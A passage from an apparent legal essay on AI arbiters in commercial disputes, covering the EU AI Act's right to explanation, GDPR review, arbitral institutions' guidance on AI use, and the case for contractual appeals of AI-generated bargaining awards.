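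Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system a right to an explanation from the organisation that used it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human reviewed the decision, unlike article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only fully automated decisions. But it doesn't let anyone reverse the award.

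The duties for systems in Annex III were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it applies only to systems that count as high-risk. If a party invokes it before December 2, 2027, the operator will probably reply that the high-risk classification doesn't apply yet.

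| Legal route | Individuals | Companies | Awards reviewed by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aside an arbitration award | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR explanation and human review | Yes | No | Only if the AI's output in effect decides |
| AI Act explanation | Yes, securely from December 2027 | Unclear | Yes |

It is unclear whether article 86 of the AI Act covers companies, because it refers to an "affected person" without defining the term. Companies have some fundamental rights in EU law, such as the right to a fair trial, but the article's references to health and safety suggest that the drafters had human beings in mind.

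### What arbitral institutions require

Institutions have issued guidance, mostly for human arbitrators who use AI as a tool. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the AAA's guidance requires arbitrators to exercise independent human judgment, check AI output against trusted sources, and tell the parties which tools they used. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb), a professional body based in London, advises that arbitrators "should not relinquish their decision-making powers to AI", according to Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration*. It also encourages them to consult the parties about using AI.

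Daily Jus' *AI and Exceeding Power* (2025) notes that the CIArb guideline isn't binding. The AAA's broader standards for AI in dispute resolution include explainability and accountability, but the first Mondaq briefing notes that these standards don't explain how a party would prove misuse or what the remedy would be. A breach of guidance is therefore mainly useful as evidence. If the parties write the guidance into their contract or the arbitrator's first procedural order, a breach becomes a departure from the agreed procedure, which is a ground for challenge under the Model Law.

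The required disclosure is also too narrow for a simulated bargain. An arbitrator could truthfully tell the two firms which program produced the draft, and A would still not know whether the program had used Nash's rule or assumed B would have other work without a deal. Firms that want this information should ask for it in the contract.

### Finality and a second look

The case against letting courts review simulated bargains is fairly strong. Many of the disputes are small, so an appeal could easily cost more than the amount at stake. A wealthy party could also use appeals to wear down a poorer one. Bargaining awards would be especially vulnerable to appeal, because the loser can almost always find a respectable rule that would have given it more, and a judge would have no legal basis for preferring one such rule to another.

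Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that accuracy isn't enough to make people regard an AI system's authority as rightful. They also need reasons they can understand and a credible way to have decisions reconsidered, with accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress. Abiri is mainly concerned with the power of governments and large platforms. The argument applies less strongly to two firms that freely chose an AI arbiter than to customers who had no real choice but to accept one in a company's standard terms.

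A human arbitrator's mistake usually affects one dispute, but an AI arbiter that uses the wrong baseline for unequal legal costs will repeat the mistake in every dispute of that kind. If each award is final, there may be no one with the power to stop it. Reviewing an AI arbiter's award can also be cheaper than repeating a hearing, since a rerun with one corrected input may take minutes. The argument that finality saves time and money is therefore weaker for AI awards, although the other side still needs time to respond.

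Parties can agree to an appeal within the arbitration, even though *Hall Street* prevents them from expanding a federal court's review. The AAA has optional rules for appeals to a new panel. Such a clause could give each of the two firms 14 days to identify a wrong input or a departure from the agreed rule and to show how many hours the error shifted. A human who didn't design the system could then correct the input and rerun the calculation. If the contract also barred the reviewer from replacing the agreed rule with one that seemed fairer, A could recover the 10 hours it lost to B's nonexistent work, but it couldn't use the appeal to ask for 72.
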